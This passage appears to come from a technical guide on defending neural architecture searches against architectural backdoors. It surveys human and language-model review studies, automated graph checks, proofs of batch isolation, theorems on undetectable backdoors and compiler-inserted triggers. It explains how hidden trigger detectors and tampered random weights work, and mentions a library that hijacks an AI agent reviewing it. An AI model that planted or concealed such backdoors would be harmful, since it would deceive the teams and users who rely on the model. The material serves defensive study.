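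The attacker needs to know the supernet's design and the rules by which the device selects sub-networks, and cannot influence which sub-network the device selects. The paper also acknowledges that linking a chosen sub-network to a real situation, such as a storm, remains a challenge.

A team can decide in advance which sub-networks it will allow. If the car needs only three, the team can test those thoroughly and block the rest, however large the supernet is. The team in the 12-layer example doesn't need this precaution because it retrains the selected network from scratch, which discards the weights that hold the backdoor.

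## Reviewing component code with people and language models

Reading code can't reveal a weakness that arises only when a search combines harmless operations. It is better suited to the contributed operation in the 12-layer example, which is a single block of code that exists before the search starts. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) point out in *Not In My Git Yard* that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used open-source software projects. Their automatic detector monitors the requests a program makes to the operating system, on the premise that any meaningful backdoor in a program's code has to make some. A dormant component can do its work by changing a few numbers inside the network, without making any such requests, so someone has to read its arithmetic.

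### Questions to ask of each operation

Before opening the code, the reviewer should write down what the operation is supposed to compute. The package's documentation might describe the team's sixth operation as a 3×3 convolution followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Every line of code should correspond to some part of that description. If a line doesn't, the contributor has to explain it, however well the operation performs.

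The reviewer also needs to know which inputs the operation reads. Layer 7 needs only the output of layer 6. If its code also reads the original image, the class scores, other images in the batch or values stored elsewhere in the program, there should be a good reason. Langford and colleagues advise tracing the few kinds of data that an attacker could interpret in advance and checking that nothing alters them before they reach the layers that learn. This leaves much less code to read, but it would miss a detector that worked on ordinary learned features.

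Branches without learned weights deserve the closest review because retraining doesn't change them. Many, such as pooling and ReLU, are harmless. A chain of several fixed steps is more unusual, especially if its result multiplies or replaces the main output. Langford and colleagues suggest banning such chains by default and allowing known exceptions, such as Mish, a common activation function made of several fixed steps. They would also ban operations that generate the weights of other layers, because these operations can reprogram a whole network.

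Each constant should have a reason that the reviewer can check. Image code often contains 0.485 and 0.229, the mean and standard deviation of the red values in ImageNet. Networks designed by a search tend to contain many numbers whose purpose is less obvious. The definition of MobileNetV3, a widely used compact network, contains 15 rows of them, mostly setting the sizes of its layers. These are less worrying than a constant that the code compares with its input. But an operation without odd constants isn't necessarily safe, since half of the twelve backdoor types that Langford and colleagues built store no constants.

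Finally, the reviewer should compare the operation line by line with a trusted reference version, if there is one, and ask the contributor to explain any differences. Some differences are normal. For example, some convolutions in PyTorch's ResNet18 use a different stride from the original paper. A backdoor may account for only a few lines, since it added a median of nine in minimal implementations of the twelve backdoor types. A new operation has no reference version, so the best substitute is the nearest standard operation, and the contributor should explain every difference from it.

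### Eleven developers, two minutes per file

Langford and colleagues tested how well people find architectural backdoors without such a procedure. They recruited 11 people from one university's computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five doctoral students. Each participant read five pairs of network definitions, with a minute for each definition, and chose the one they preferred from each pair. They didn't yet know that the study was about backdoors. The researchers then explained what an architectural backdoor was and gave them two minutes per file to point out anything suspicious.

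In the first part, 36 of the 55 comparisons paired a backdoored network with a clean one, and participants preferred the backdoored one in 12 of these (33%). We can learn little about backdoors from this figure, because the two networks in each pair had different designs. All ten people who saw one pair of clean networks chose the same network. Participants mostly gave reasons such as simplicity, familiarity and coding style. The few who noticed a backdoor dismissed it as a part of the network they didn't really understand.

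In the second, more informative part, participants read backdoored files 30 times and found the backdoor in 11 of those readings (37%). (The paper lists the total as 10, but its rows add up to 11, which matches the percentage.) Participants had low confidence in about half of their correct answers. They also read clean files 25 times and suspected something in 10 of those readings (40%), so they were about as likely to raise a false alarm over a clean file as to find a real backdoor.

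Among harmless code, reviewers most often suspected downloads of trained weights from an outside link, followed by image rescaling with fixed numbers. Both suspicions were reasonable, because other kinds of attack can use either technique. An auditor should record such findings separately, because they may be real problems even though they don't show that the layer contains a trigger.

### Fourteen practitioners with a clean copy to compare

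Briglia and colleagues ran a similar study in 2026 with their own backdoor for models that handle images and text. Their 14 participants were ten doctoral students, one master's student and three people from industry. Each received four files: clean and altered definitions of two models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP.

For the first 15 minutes, the participants knew nothing about backdoors and chose the version they preferred. Eight of the 14 preferred the altered file for Qwen3-VL and ten preferred it for BLIP, and none raised a security concern. These results suggest that the alteration didn't put people off, but they don't show that people are drawn to altered code. If all 14 had chosen by tossing a coin, ten or more would have picked the altered file about 9% of the time. This comparison is cleaner than the one by Langford and colleagues because both files defined the same model.

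The researchers then warned the participants that a backdoor might be present, described in general terms how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes. One of the 14 found the mechanism in Qwen3-VL. Nobody found it in BLIP, and several pointed to harmless parts instead. After this result, Briglia and colleagues turned to a detector that monitors the model while it runs. The section on checking the search run covers this detector.

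Both studies are small, and both research teams warn against drawing statistical conclusions. One success in 14 is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 31%. For 11 in 30, the range is roughly 22% to 54%, and even that is too narrow because the same people read several files each. The sessions were also short. Participants had five minutes for four files, or 75 seconds per file, though they had already spent a quarter of an hour with them. A real reviewer could spend a day on one operation and would probably do better.

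In another respect the studies were easier than a real audit. Participants received only the relevant files, so they didn't have to find them in a package with hundreds of others. Those in the 2026 study even had a clean version of each model to compare with the altered one. The backdoor made up only 1% to 1.5% of the file, so a program that highlights differences should have greatly narrowed the search. The paper doesn't report whether anyone used one.

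Both studies also asked people to spot something suspicious. Nobody has measured how well reviewers do when they must instead account for every line. This takes longer, but it keeps strange code from passing merely because the reader assumes someone else understands it.

### Adding more reviewers

If one reviewer finds a backdoor with probability p, and the reviewers' chances are independent, then

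chance that at least one of n reviewers finds it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If three reviewers work independently and each has the 37% detection rate from the first study, the chance that at least one detects a malicious operation is 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%. At Qwen3-VL's rate of one in 14, the chance is only about 20%. False alarms add up in the same way. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of suspecting something in a clean operation, at least one of the three will do so 78% of the time.

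The 75% is probably too high because the reviewers wouldn't be independent: some backdoors are harder for everyone to see. In the study by Langford and colleagues, participants found one file's backdoor in four of five readings and another's in only one of eight. At those rates, at least one of three reviewers would find the first backdoor 99% of the time and the second 33% of the time. Applying the formula to each of the six backdoored files, then averaging the results weighted by each file's number of readings, gives about 61%. Each file had very few readings, so the 61% is rough, and the direction of the correction is more reliable than its size.

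Shared training among reviewers can have the same effect. Langford and colleagues noticed that their participants often chose the same network in the first part of the study, and suggested this might be because the participants came from the same department. Three engineers from one team are likely to find the same things normal. They can find more if they have different jobs, such as one tracing the inputs while another compares the code with the reference version.

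### Language models in January 2024

Langford and colleagues also gave their six backdoored files to two chatbots of the time, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. Bard found the backdoor in about half of the files when the researchers asked general questions, but ChatGPT found almost nothing. The abstract's claim that language models outperformed humans is true only of Bard.

Bard also raised false alarms. When asked only whether anything looked suspicious, it flagged five harmless components in one clean network and four in another. A more specific question didn't reliably help. When the prompt defined an architectural backdoor and gave an example, Bard identified only two of the six.

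Much stronger models have long since replaced both chatbots, so these results are outdated. But this appears to be the only published test of language models on backdoored network definitions. Newer evidence comes from other kinds of code.

### Newer models and their false alarms

The largest recent test of false alarms comes from Amazon's cloud-computing company. AWS's *The state of AI for security* presents a benchmark of code samples in 16 programming languages, about half with a real security flaw and half that look risky but are safe. Twelve models had to label each sample. Asked directly, they missed few flaws but wrongly flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe code. When the prompt demanded a proof that someone could exploit the flaw, false alarms fell to between 10% and 64%, but the models missed 7% to 44% of the real flaws. Four of the models show how the trade-off varies:

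| Model | Safe code flagged, asked directly | Flaws missed, asked directly | Safe code flagged, proof required | Flaws missed, proof required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |

These rates are worse than a team should expect on everyday code. AWS discarded samples that leading models easily labelled correctly, and each model had to answer in a single pass, without running anything or looking at other files. The twelve models also don't include the newest ones. The pattern still matters for layers, because ordinary layers contain many masks, gates and fixed steps that could look like part of a trigger detector.

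Models also raised many false alarms in other tests. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) gave general-purpose models single functions to judge and measured false-positive rates of 15% to 46%, compared with 9.7% for the specialised model that the paper favours. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested three open models on whole repositories, and a substantial share of their findings were wrong.

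All of these tests concern flaws that look accidental. A test of deliberately planted backdoors is closer to the auditor's problem, although it used compiled programs without their source code. Quesma's *Claude Can Code. Can It Detect Backdoors in Binaries?* reports that the best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, found relatively obvious backdoors 49% of the time, and that most models often flagged clean programs. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, which ranks 26 models, has since placed another model above it. Source code should be easier to read, but a dormant layer may be less obvious than these backdoors.

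*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) also reports tests of 13 models. Its findings are relevant to ordinary malware that a contributed package might carry, but not to a layer whose arithmetic is the problem.

### How models miss things

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026), by two Airbnb engineers, measures how many known flaws language models find in a company's real code. In the first test, three models reviewed 40 proposed code changes that had each introduced a flaw. GPT-5.5 found 52% of the flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32% and Claude Opus 4.7 found 18%. In the second test, the models searched 49 snapshots of the company's code, each taken just before engineers fixed a known flaw. Sonnet 4.6 found 71% of these flaws, GPT-5.5 found 61% and Opus 4.7 found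 37%.

The study didn't measure false alarms, since an unexpected finding might be a real flaw that nobody had reported. GPT-5.5 also judged whether each finding matched the known flaw, so the scoring may have favoured its own answers.

An auditor can learn more from the records of what the models did than from their scores. On 12 of the 40 code changes, Opus 4.7 reported no problems without opening any files for context. These were mostly small changes, such as a one-line edit to a parameter, and a nine-line addition to a layer might look just as minor. In this test, the models were instructed to report only well-supported problems in the new code. When they were instructed to do a full audit in stages in the second test, all three models explored about twice as much.

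Sonnet 4.6 sometimes noticed the relevant code but drew the wrong conclusion. In one case, it described a way around an access check as an unconventional coding approach, while GPT-5.5 recognised that anyone could use it to trigger a privileged action. The students who noticed a backdoor but dismissed it made a similar mistake.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also found four classes of flaw that all three models consistently missed. Finding one of them required following a user's input through many layers of software to the place where it does harm, which resembles tracing a trigger from the image to the class scores. The models' misses are therefore no more independent than those of three colleagues, so the formula for several reviewers would overstate what the models find together.

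### Using a language model in the audit

False alarms are manageable when there is little code to check. The team in the example has one contributed operation, so it can ask several models about it directly and investigate every complaint, even though most models will probably flag something. Checking the 1,255 outside modules that Yoshimura and colleagues harvested would take much longer. If all of them were safe and Claude Opus 5's false-alarm rates carried over, the model would flag about 520 when asked directly and about 310 when required to supply a proof. At half an hour per flag, one person would need about four weeks to check even the shorter list, and the model might still miss a malicious module.

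A language model is more useful when it answers the reviewer's questions one at a time and cites the line of code behind each answer. General questions such as "is this suspicious?" often produce long lists of harmless oddities. The model can also try to construct an input on which the operation behaves differently from the reference version, and the team can run that input to check the claim. Failure to find such an input doesn't clear the operation, because the trigger may be a pattern that nobody would guess.

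The code under review may also attack the reviewer. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes how a third-party library could take control of an AI agent that a user had asked to assess the library. AI agents that review code therefore need an isolated machine, just as human reviewers do.

A team can measure the error rates of its own reviewers, whether people or language models, instead of relying on rates from these studies. It could mix some of the example implementations that Langford and colleagues published of their backdoors with clean operations from its own search space, then count misses and false alarms. Language models may have seen the published examples in training, which would inflate their scores, but the test would still show whether a reviewer tends to approve strange code or suspect everything.

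If nobody can explain part of a contributed operation after all this, the team should leave the operation out. In the example, five others would remain in the search space.

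## Automated checks of components and the limits of proof

Human reviewers get tired and excuse code they don't understand. Automated checks avoid both problems, but each tests only a narrow property that someone has defined precisely. The table lists checks the team in the 12-layer example could run on its sixth operation, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What could still be wrong |
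|---|---|---|
| Inventory, pinned versions, hashes and signatures | The team runs the files it audited, from the publisher it expected | The publisher's own files are harmful |
| Import on an isolated machine | The import did nothing suspicious on that machine | The layer's arithmetic is harmful |
| List of permitted basic operations | The graph has no operation that runs commands or reads files | Permitted operations combine into a trigger detector |
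| Comparison with a trusted implementation | The outputs match on the inputs tested | They differ on an input nobody tried |
| Search of the computational graph | No recognisable data gets around the learned layers | A detector works on learned features |
| Interval bounds | A branch's output stays within known limits | The limits are too wide to reveal an idle branch |
| Information-flow proof | One user's input can't affect another user's output | A trigger changes the attacker's own result |

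### Inventories, hashes and signatures

The inventory lists each candidate operation with its package, its version, the file that defines it and everything that file imports. It also records a hash of each file, like the checksums in a lock file. The search program can recompute the hashes in seconds before it starts, and stop if one differs.

A signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file, which protects against an outsider who swaps the file on its way to the team. But in LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026, the company's own release pipeline signed the malicious version, so a valid signature is no evidence that the contents are harmless.

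Langford and colleagues argue that records of origin should cover architectures and their individual parts as well as data and weights. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 argument that trusting code ultimately means trusting the people who wrote it, because even a careful reader of the code can't rule out a tampered compiler. Even with a perfect record of origin for the sixth operation, the team would learn only which strangers wrote it. Public model hubs also lack common auditing standards, according to Childress and colleagues, so each team has to decide how far to trust a publisher's signature.

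### Isolation and permitted operations

The next step is to import the package on an isolated machine and log every file it opens and every connection it attempts. A clean log is evidence only about that import on that machine, because malware can be written to activate later or under other conditions.

The team can then export the layer as a computational graph, in a format such as ONNX, and keep the graph instead of the Python code. This limits an attacker to the operations that the format supports, but some formats support dangerous ones. Childress and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers hid operations that run system commands inside an exported TensorFlow model. The commands ran when someone loaded the model, and its predictions stayed the same.

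A list of permitted operations blocks this. A program reads the graph without running it and rejects any operation that isn't on the list. For an image layer, the list can be short: convolution, pooling, addition, multiplication, reshaping and a few activation functions.

The list should name permitted operations rather than forbidden ones, because Langford and colleagues found that the number of ways to build trigger logic grows exponentially with the number of operations used. Even a few permitted operations can still be combined into a trigger detector, so the program should also flag chains of several fixed steps. It can apply that rule to every module in a harvested search space like the one Yoshimura and colleagues built, which has 1,422 modules, too many for a human reviewer to read closely.

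### Comparison with a trusted implementation

If the documentation describes the sixth operation as a 3×3 convolution followed by a ReLU, the team can test that description by copying the same weights into the contributed layer and a trusted version, feeding both the same images and comparing the outputs. The team should compare the gradients too, because a layer with correct outputs and wrong gradients would sabotage training.

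The outputs needn't match exactly, because the order of calculations affects how computers round numbers. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared three models before and after compilation and found differences below one millionth. A tolerance slightly above that would allow for rounding and still catch a layer that replaces its output.

If a layer misbehaves on a share p of inputs, the chance that N independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ᴺ. A malicious layer that fails on one image in 1,000 has less than a 1% chance of passing 5,000 such tests.

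A trigger can be far rarer. For example, a detector might respond only when nine greyscale pixels in one place have exactly the right values. Each pixel has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁹, or about 4.7 × 10²¹, possible patterns. A billion random images would have about one chance in 4.7 trillion of including the right one. At a billion images per second, finding it would take about 150,000 years on average. Testing with real photographs may not work any better, because the attacker can choose a pattern that photographs don't contain.

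Random testing works much better against a crude detector. If each of the nine pixels only has to fall in the right quarter of the brightness range, one random image in 262,144 sets it off, and a million random images would find it 98% of the time. The test is therefore worth running, but a pass doesn't prove that the component is safe.

Comparing the graphs is a stronger check than comparing outputs. If the contributed layer and the trusted one have the same operations, connections and constants, they compute the same function for any weights. But a team usually adds a contributed operation because it is new, so there may be no trusted version to compare it with.

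### Searching the graph for unlearned routes

A trigger detector that survives retraining needs data whose meaning the attacker knew in advance, and it needs a route that learned weights don't scramble. A program can look for such routes in three steps:

1. Mark every step in the graph that has learned weights.
2. Start from the raw image, the class scores and any frozen features.
3. Follow the connections forward, stop at each marked step, and report every place where an unmarked route joins the main computation.

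In an ordinary network that begins with a convolution, the route from the image stops at that convolution. If layer 1 is instead the contributed operation with a hidden detector, the route passes through the detector, which has no learned weights, to the point where the detector's result multiplies the convolution's output. The program reports that point. When the team checks the operation on its own before the search, it should treat the operation's input as a raw image, because the search may place the operation at layer 1.

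Automated checks also flag many harmless designs, including pooling at layer 1 and connections that deliberately reuse the image. Langford and colleagues show that part of the graph of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, looks much like a backdoor. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that a defender could reject every architecture with a direct connection from input to output. This is practical for a simple classifier but would rule out some useful designs.

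The visualisation program torchviz draws only the parts of a network that have parameters, so according to Langford and colleagues most architectural backdoors don't appear in its drawings. Even a complete drawing may be too large to inspect by eye. The graph of the language model Gemma-2B has more than 4,000 operations, and two of the attacks in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* together add only 19.

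### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation calculates the range of values that each step of a network can produce. It replaces every input with a lower and an upper limit and carries both through the arithmetic. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggested in their preprint that the method could reveal components whose outputs always stay within fixed limits, but they didn't test this.

For a small example, let pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and suppose the team's camera only produces values between 0.1 and 0.9. A branch in the contributed layer takes two neighbouring pixels, p and q, and computes

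10 × max(0, p − q − 0.9)

| Step | Camera's range | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 to 1 |
| p − q | −0.8 to 0.8 | −1 to 1 |
| p − q − 0.9 | −1.7 to −0.1 | −1.9 to 0.1 |
| max(0, p − q − 0.9) | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Times 10 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1 |

The branch always gives zero on the camera's images and becomes active only when a nearly white pixel is next to a nearly black one. The contributor should explain why the layer needs it. If there is no good explanation, the team can delete the branch without changing any result within the camera's range.

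The check is less useful when the photographs already contain pure black and pure white, because the calculated range is then 0 to 1. The team can still record the branch's output on many real images. They should ask the same question about a branch that could reach 1 but has stayed at 0 on 100,000 photographs.

Interval bounds can also be too wide. The method treats the two appearances of x in x − x as unrelated, so for x between 0 and 1 it gives a range of −1 to 1, although x − x is always 0. It can therefore miss a constant branch. When it reports one, the branch is constant over the stated range, but it may be leftover code rather than an attack.

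### Proving that users' data stay separate

The most complete proof available for public models concerns batching, where an architectural backdoor can leak or change another user's result. In the paper on within-batch data stealing, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues present a program, the Batch Isolation Checker, that tries to prove this can't happen. The property is called non-interference. For a batch with input x from user 1 and input y from user 2, it requires that

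user 1's output for (x, y) = user 1's output for (x, y′), for every x, y and y′

In other words, changing user 2's input never changes user 1's output.

The checker gives each user a number and labels every value in the graph with the lowest and highest user numbers that could have influenced it. A value computed only from user 2's input has the label (2, 2). Adding it to a value from user 3 gives (2, 3), where the two numbers differ because the result depends on more than one user. Model weights have an empty label, which leaves other labels unchanged. The checker doesn't need a full list of users for each value because a safe output must depend on exactly one.

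Each type of operation has its own rule for labels. A ReLU keeps the label of its input. A convolution merges the labels of all the values that feed into each result. Reshaping moves the labels along with the values. Operations that select values by position need more complex rules, and the checker marks random values separately because a random position could pick out any user's data. A merged label can never become a single user's label again. Finally, the checker compares each output's label with the user who should receive it.

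The checker works without knowledge of the trigger. In the data-stealing attack, the trigger decides whether the attacker receives their own result or the victim's. The analysis allows for both possibilities, so it gives the attacker's output a mixed label and the model fails the check. Küchler and colleagues did not test detection on their own attacks, because the checker catches them by construction.

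They ran the analysis on 1,680 public model files. It found leaks in 269, proved 361 safe and reached neither verdict on the remaining 1,050. The analysis requires fixed array sizes, a model that uses batches and a rule for every operation in the graph, and many public files don't meet those conditions. The slowest analysis took less than 30 minutes.

The operation behind the leaks compresses numbers to 8 bits to save memory. It divides the range between the smallest and largest values in the whole batch into 255 steps. If user 1's values run from −1 to 1, each step is about 0.008. If user 2's input adds a value of 9, each step grows to about 0.039, and the operation rounds user 1's numbers five times more coarsely. The checker's 269 reports are correct, because one user's input does affect another's result, but they are false alarms for an auditor looking for malice.

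The checker can also report a violation when the property holds. For example, if a model adds another user's value and then subtracts it, the result is unaffected but its label stays mixed. Küchler and colleagues don't say how often this happens.

Each proof holds only for the input sizes the checker analysed, so a team has to check every size it deploys. The proof also does not cover timing leaks, and it assumes that the server and the compiler work correctly. More importantly for the 12-layer example, the check would pass a dormant component that reads a trigger in the attacker's own picture and changes only that picture's label, because nobody else's data is involved.

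### Why "contains no backdoor" is different

Non-interference is provable because it has an exact definition that doesn't depend on what the model is for. A definition of "no backdoor" would have to separate intended from unintended behaviour. For an image classifier, that means knowing the right answer for every possible image, and teams use neural networks because they have no formula for those answers. Without such a formula, a network that mislabels a few strange images could contain a backdoor or could simply be making mistakes.

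Auditors therefore have to prove substitute properties. Childress and colleagues describe verification programs, such as Reluplex and Marabou, that check whether any input very close to a given clean image can set off hidden behaviour. The program returns either a certificate that no input in that neighbourhood does so or an input that does. The certificate covers only that neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood allows each pixel to change by at most 0.01, the certificate doesn't cover a checkerboard trigger that turns black pixels white.

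Size is the other obstacle. A ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off units. Verifiers can rule out many combinations at once, but Childress and colleagues report that beyond roughly ten million parameters they run out of time or give bounds too loose to be useful. A single contributed layer is much smaller. For example, a 3×3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights. But the weights don't exist until the team trains the network, so a proof made before training has to hold for all possible weights. This is another reason to compare the layer's graph with that of a trusted version wherever one exists.

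### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that better testing can't always find what random testing misses. Their first theorem covers an examiner who can send inputs to a model but can't look inside it. An attacker can add a hidden check for a digital signature to any classifier, and only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient procedure for testing the model from outside, random or otherwise, can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The theorem doesn't rule out that an examiner who reads the code might notice the hidden check.

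Another theorem applies even when the examiner can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple families of models, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. The malicious trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers. Telling the resulting model from an honestly trained one would require efficiently solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The paper's summary that detecting backdoors "is impossible" is broader than these theorems, because neither covers an examiner with full access to an ordinary deep network.

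A later paper, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), comes closer to that case. It extends the result to networks trained by any method, but only if even the honest trainer scrambles the finished network with a powerful cryptographic technique. That technique is still far too slow for practical use.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) plants backdoors in standard image classifiers by altering their trained weights. The trigger worked more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, and three detectors did little better than guessing. However, the proof compares the altered network with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights, not with the original itself. The attack also lowered accuracy by up to about eight percentage points, which a team with the original's test results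 might notice. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies the 2022 approach to similar networks. Its trigger made one network label 93% of ships as trucks, but it also worked on a clean network 33% of the time.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a result that holds even against an examiner with unlimited computing time. It applies to deep networks under three conditions:

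- The first layer compresses the input with random numbers that training never changes.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.

The attacker can then alter any input substantially while barely changing the output, which could make a harmful input pass for a harmless one. Hiding the backdoor requires no cryptographic assumption, though one is needed to show that nobody else can find such pairs of inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the 2022 construction for random Fourier features, where someone without the key can efficiently do better than the attacker.

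These results are less discouraging for the team in the 12-layer example, which retrains from scratch, than for someone who downloads a finished model. The team could still be attacked through a layer's starting weights, because a contributed layer often includes the code that sets them. The 2022 theorem for full access and the 2026 theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues both require only that an attacker tamper with random numbers. Nobody has tested this route in an architecture search, but guarding against it takes little work. The team can generate all the starting weights itself and reject any layer with random weights that training never updates, unless there is a good reason for them.

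### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), the main constructive reply, showed that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Its simplest example is a program that adds two numbers but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the defender picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. Even if someone has corrupted the answer for x + y, each input the program receives is now random, and it gives correct answers on most random inputs. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

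The method works because addition connects the answer for one input to the answers for others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for tasks where the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. Their proofs rely on no assumption about the model that can't be checked directly. But nobody knows a comparable rule that connects the label of one photograph to the labels of random others, so the team can't use the method on its classifier.

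### Changes made after the audit

Before deployment, a team usually exports its network and compiles it into a faster version for particular hardware. An audit of the original graph doesn't automatically cover the compiled version.

Even a compiler that has not been tampered with changes the arithmetic. It may replace (0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1) ÷ √1 with 0.1x + 0.2, which is mathematically equal but can round differently. For example, if each result is rounded to three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

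Chen and colleagues built models that exploit such differences. Before compilation, the trigger worked no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation with unmodified commercial compilers, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time. The compiled and uncompiled versions agreed on at least 99.9% of ordinary images, so a routine comparison would not have revealed the backdoor.

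This attack depends on carefully adjusted weights. Further training on clean data cut its success rate from about 100% to between 5% and 24% in the three models tested. Retraining from scratch, as the team in the example does, should remove the adjustments altogether, although Chen and colleagues didn't test that.

They also searched 100 popular public models and, for 31 of them, found inputs on which compilation reliably changed the answer, though nobody had planted these inputs. They looked for images on which the model's two leading classes were almost tied, so that a rounding difference could decide between them. The patterns that caused the change were also large, so they are less practical than a small patch. Existing methods for verifying compilers mainly check for logic errors and don't cover rounding.

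A tampered compiler is a more serious problem for a team that trains its own network, because it acts after training. Childress and colleagues describe ImpNet, an attack in which the compiler inserts a trigger detector while it translates the graph. The source code stays clean, and accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't change. To find the trigger, someone has to reverse-engineer the machine code.

The team should therefore repeat the permitted-operation check and the graph search on the version it will deploy. Langford and colleagues recommend inspecting the graph after all the compiler's optimisations, although merged operations make it harder to read. The team can also compile the network on two separate machines and compare hashes of the compiled files. If the compiler is deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same file from the same source, different hashes show that something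 has interfered with compilation on one of the machines. Matching hashes don't rule out a tampered compiler, because the same tampered copy on both machines would produce the same bad file. The team should therefore also list the compiler in the inventory, with a pinned version and its own hash.

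## Checking the search run and the architecture it returns

Suppose the sixth operation passes every check the team can make before the search. Once the search begins, the team can measure how often it picks the operation, how accurate the resulting networks are, and whether those networks need the operation. These measurements are good for detecting a sabotaging operation but poor for detecting a dormant one. But they also show how much accuracy the team would lose by removing the operation, and often it would lose none.

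### Logging the run

The most useful record is how often the controller samples each operation at each layer. The 12-layer example has 72 such counts for every pass through the training images. In the ENAS experiments by Saxena and colleagues, a pass had about 350 batches, each with a newly sampled network. A controller that samples uniformly would pick the sixth operation at layer 7 about 58 times per pass, with the count staying between 44 and 72 on about 95% of passes. Three or four of the 72 counts will usually fall outside this range by chance, so an auditor should look for a drift that lasts many passes. In DARTS, the equivalent record is each operation's share of the blend.

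If the count for an operation falls steadily, the operation probably lowers accuracy. A rising count isn't suspicious in itself, because the counts for useful operations should rise, and DARTS also favours skip connections that add little. It is more worrying if accuracy stops improving while all the counts stay near their starting level, because the search then isn't distinguishing between operations and won't eliminate a bad one. The team should also log how much the rewards differ between sampled networks, because the controller can't learn anything from equal rewards.

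The program should check for invalid numbers after every batch and stop at the first one, because shared weights can spread them quickly. If it also keeps a recent copy of the weights and a list of the blocks in use, an engineer can rerun the batch one layer at a time and find where the first invalid number appeared.

The block at that point may not be the only cause. In the two-operation attack on ENAS, each operation did much less damage without the other. Six operations form only 36 ordered pairs, so the team can try every pair on a few batches before the search starts.

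Some malicious layers produce only valid numbers. When Saxena and colleagues included six copies of a layer that adds heavy random noise, the test error rose from 25.33% to 46.73%. The accuracy log should reveal damage on that scale, but the supernet's own accuracy can be misleading, as it was in the Noise experiment with DARTS, so the team should occasionally extract the leading network and train it separately.

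### Repeating the search without the contributed operation

The team can't tell from the log of one run what the search would have found without the sixth operation, so it needs comparison runs. For these, it is better to replace the operation with a trusted equivalent than to delete it. In the example, the replacement is the team's own 3×3 convolution followed by a ReLU. Deleting the operation would make the comparison slightly unfair, because each remaining operation would get one batch in five instead of one in six.

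One run of each kind is not enough, because a search can give different results each time. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, measured this variation on CIFAR-10. They ran one search six times with different random seeds and trained each winning network ten times. The winners' average errors ranged from 2.85% to 3.00%, with a standard deviation of about 0.065 percentage points. Four DARTS searches, with each winner trained once, gave errors from 2.77% to 3.05%, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. An early, poorly tuned version of their own search gave errors from 2.98% to 4.00%, with a standard deviation of 0.44.

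A common rule of thumb converts such a spread into a number of searches:

searches needed on each side ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²

This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The table applies the rule to the three spreads, with a minimum of three searches because fewer would give very little information about the spread.

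| Standard deviation between searches | To detect 0.1 points | To detect 0.5 points | To detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.065 (each winner trained ten times) | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.12 (DARTS, each winner trained once) | 24 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.44 (poorly tuned search) | 310 | 13 | 4 |

The team has to decide how much damage is worth detecting. In the Noise experiment, the damage was almost three points, so half a point is a reasonable target. If the team runs five searches with the contributed operation and five with its own replacement, and trains each winning architecture once, it would probably detect a difference of a quarter of a point, given a standard deviation of 0.12. If each search takes up to 16 hours, as in the original ENAS work, all ten take at most a week on one graphics processor, plus the time to train the winning architectures.

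The comparison should use the average of each group, because the best result in a group depends heavily on luck. *Heed the Noise in Performance Evaluations in Neural Architecture Search* (2022) shows that the best network under one seed may not be the best under another. The networks also need full training, because rankings can change as training continues. Of Li and Talwalkar's four DARTS networks, the one with the lowest error after 100 passes had the highest after 600.

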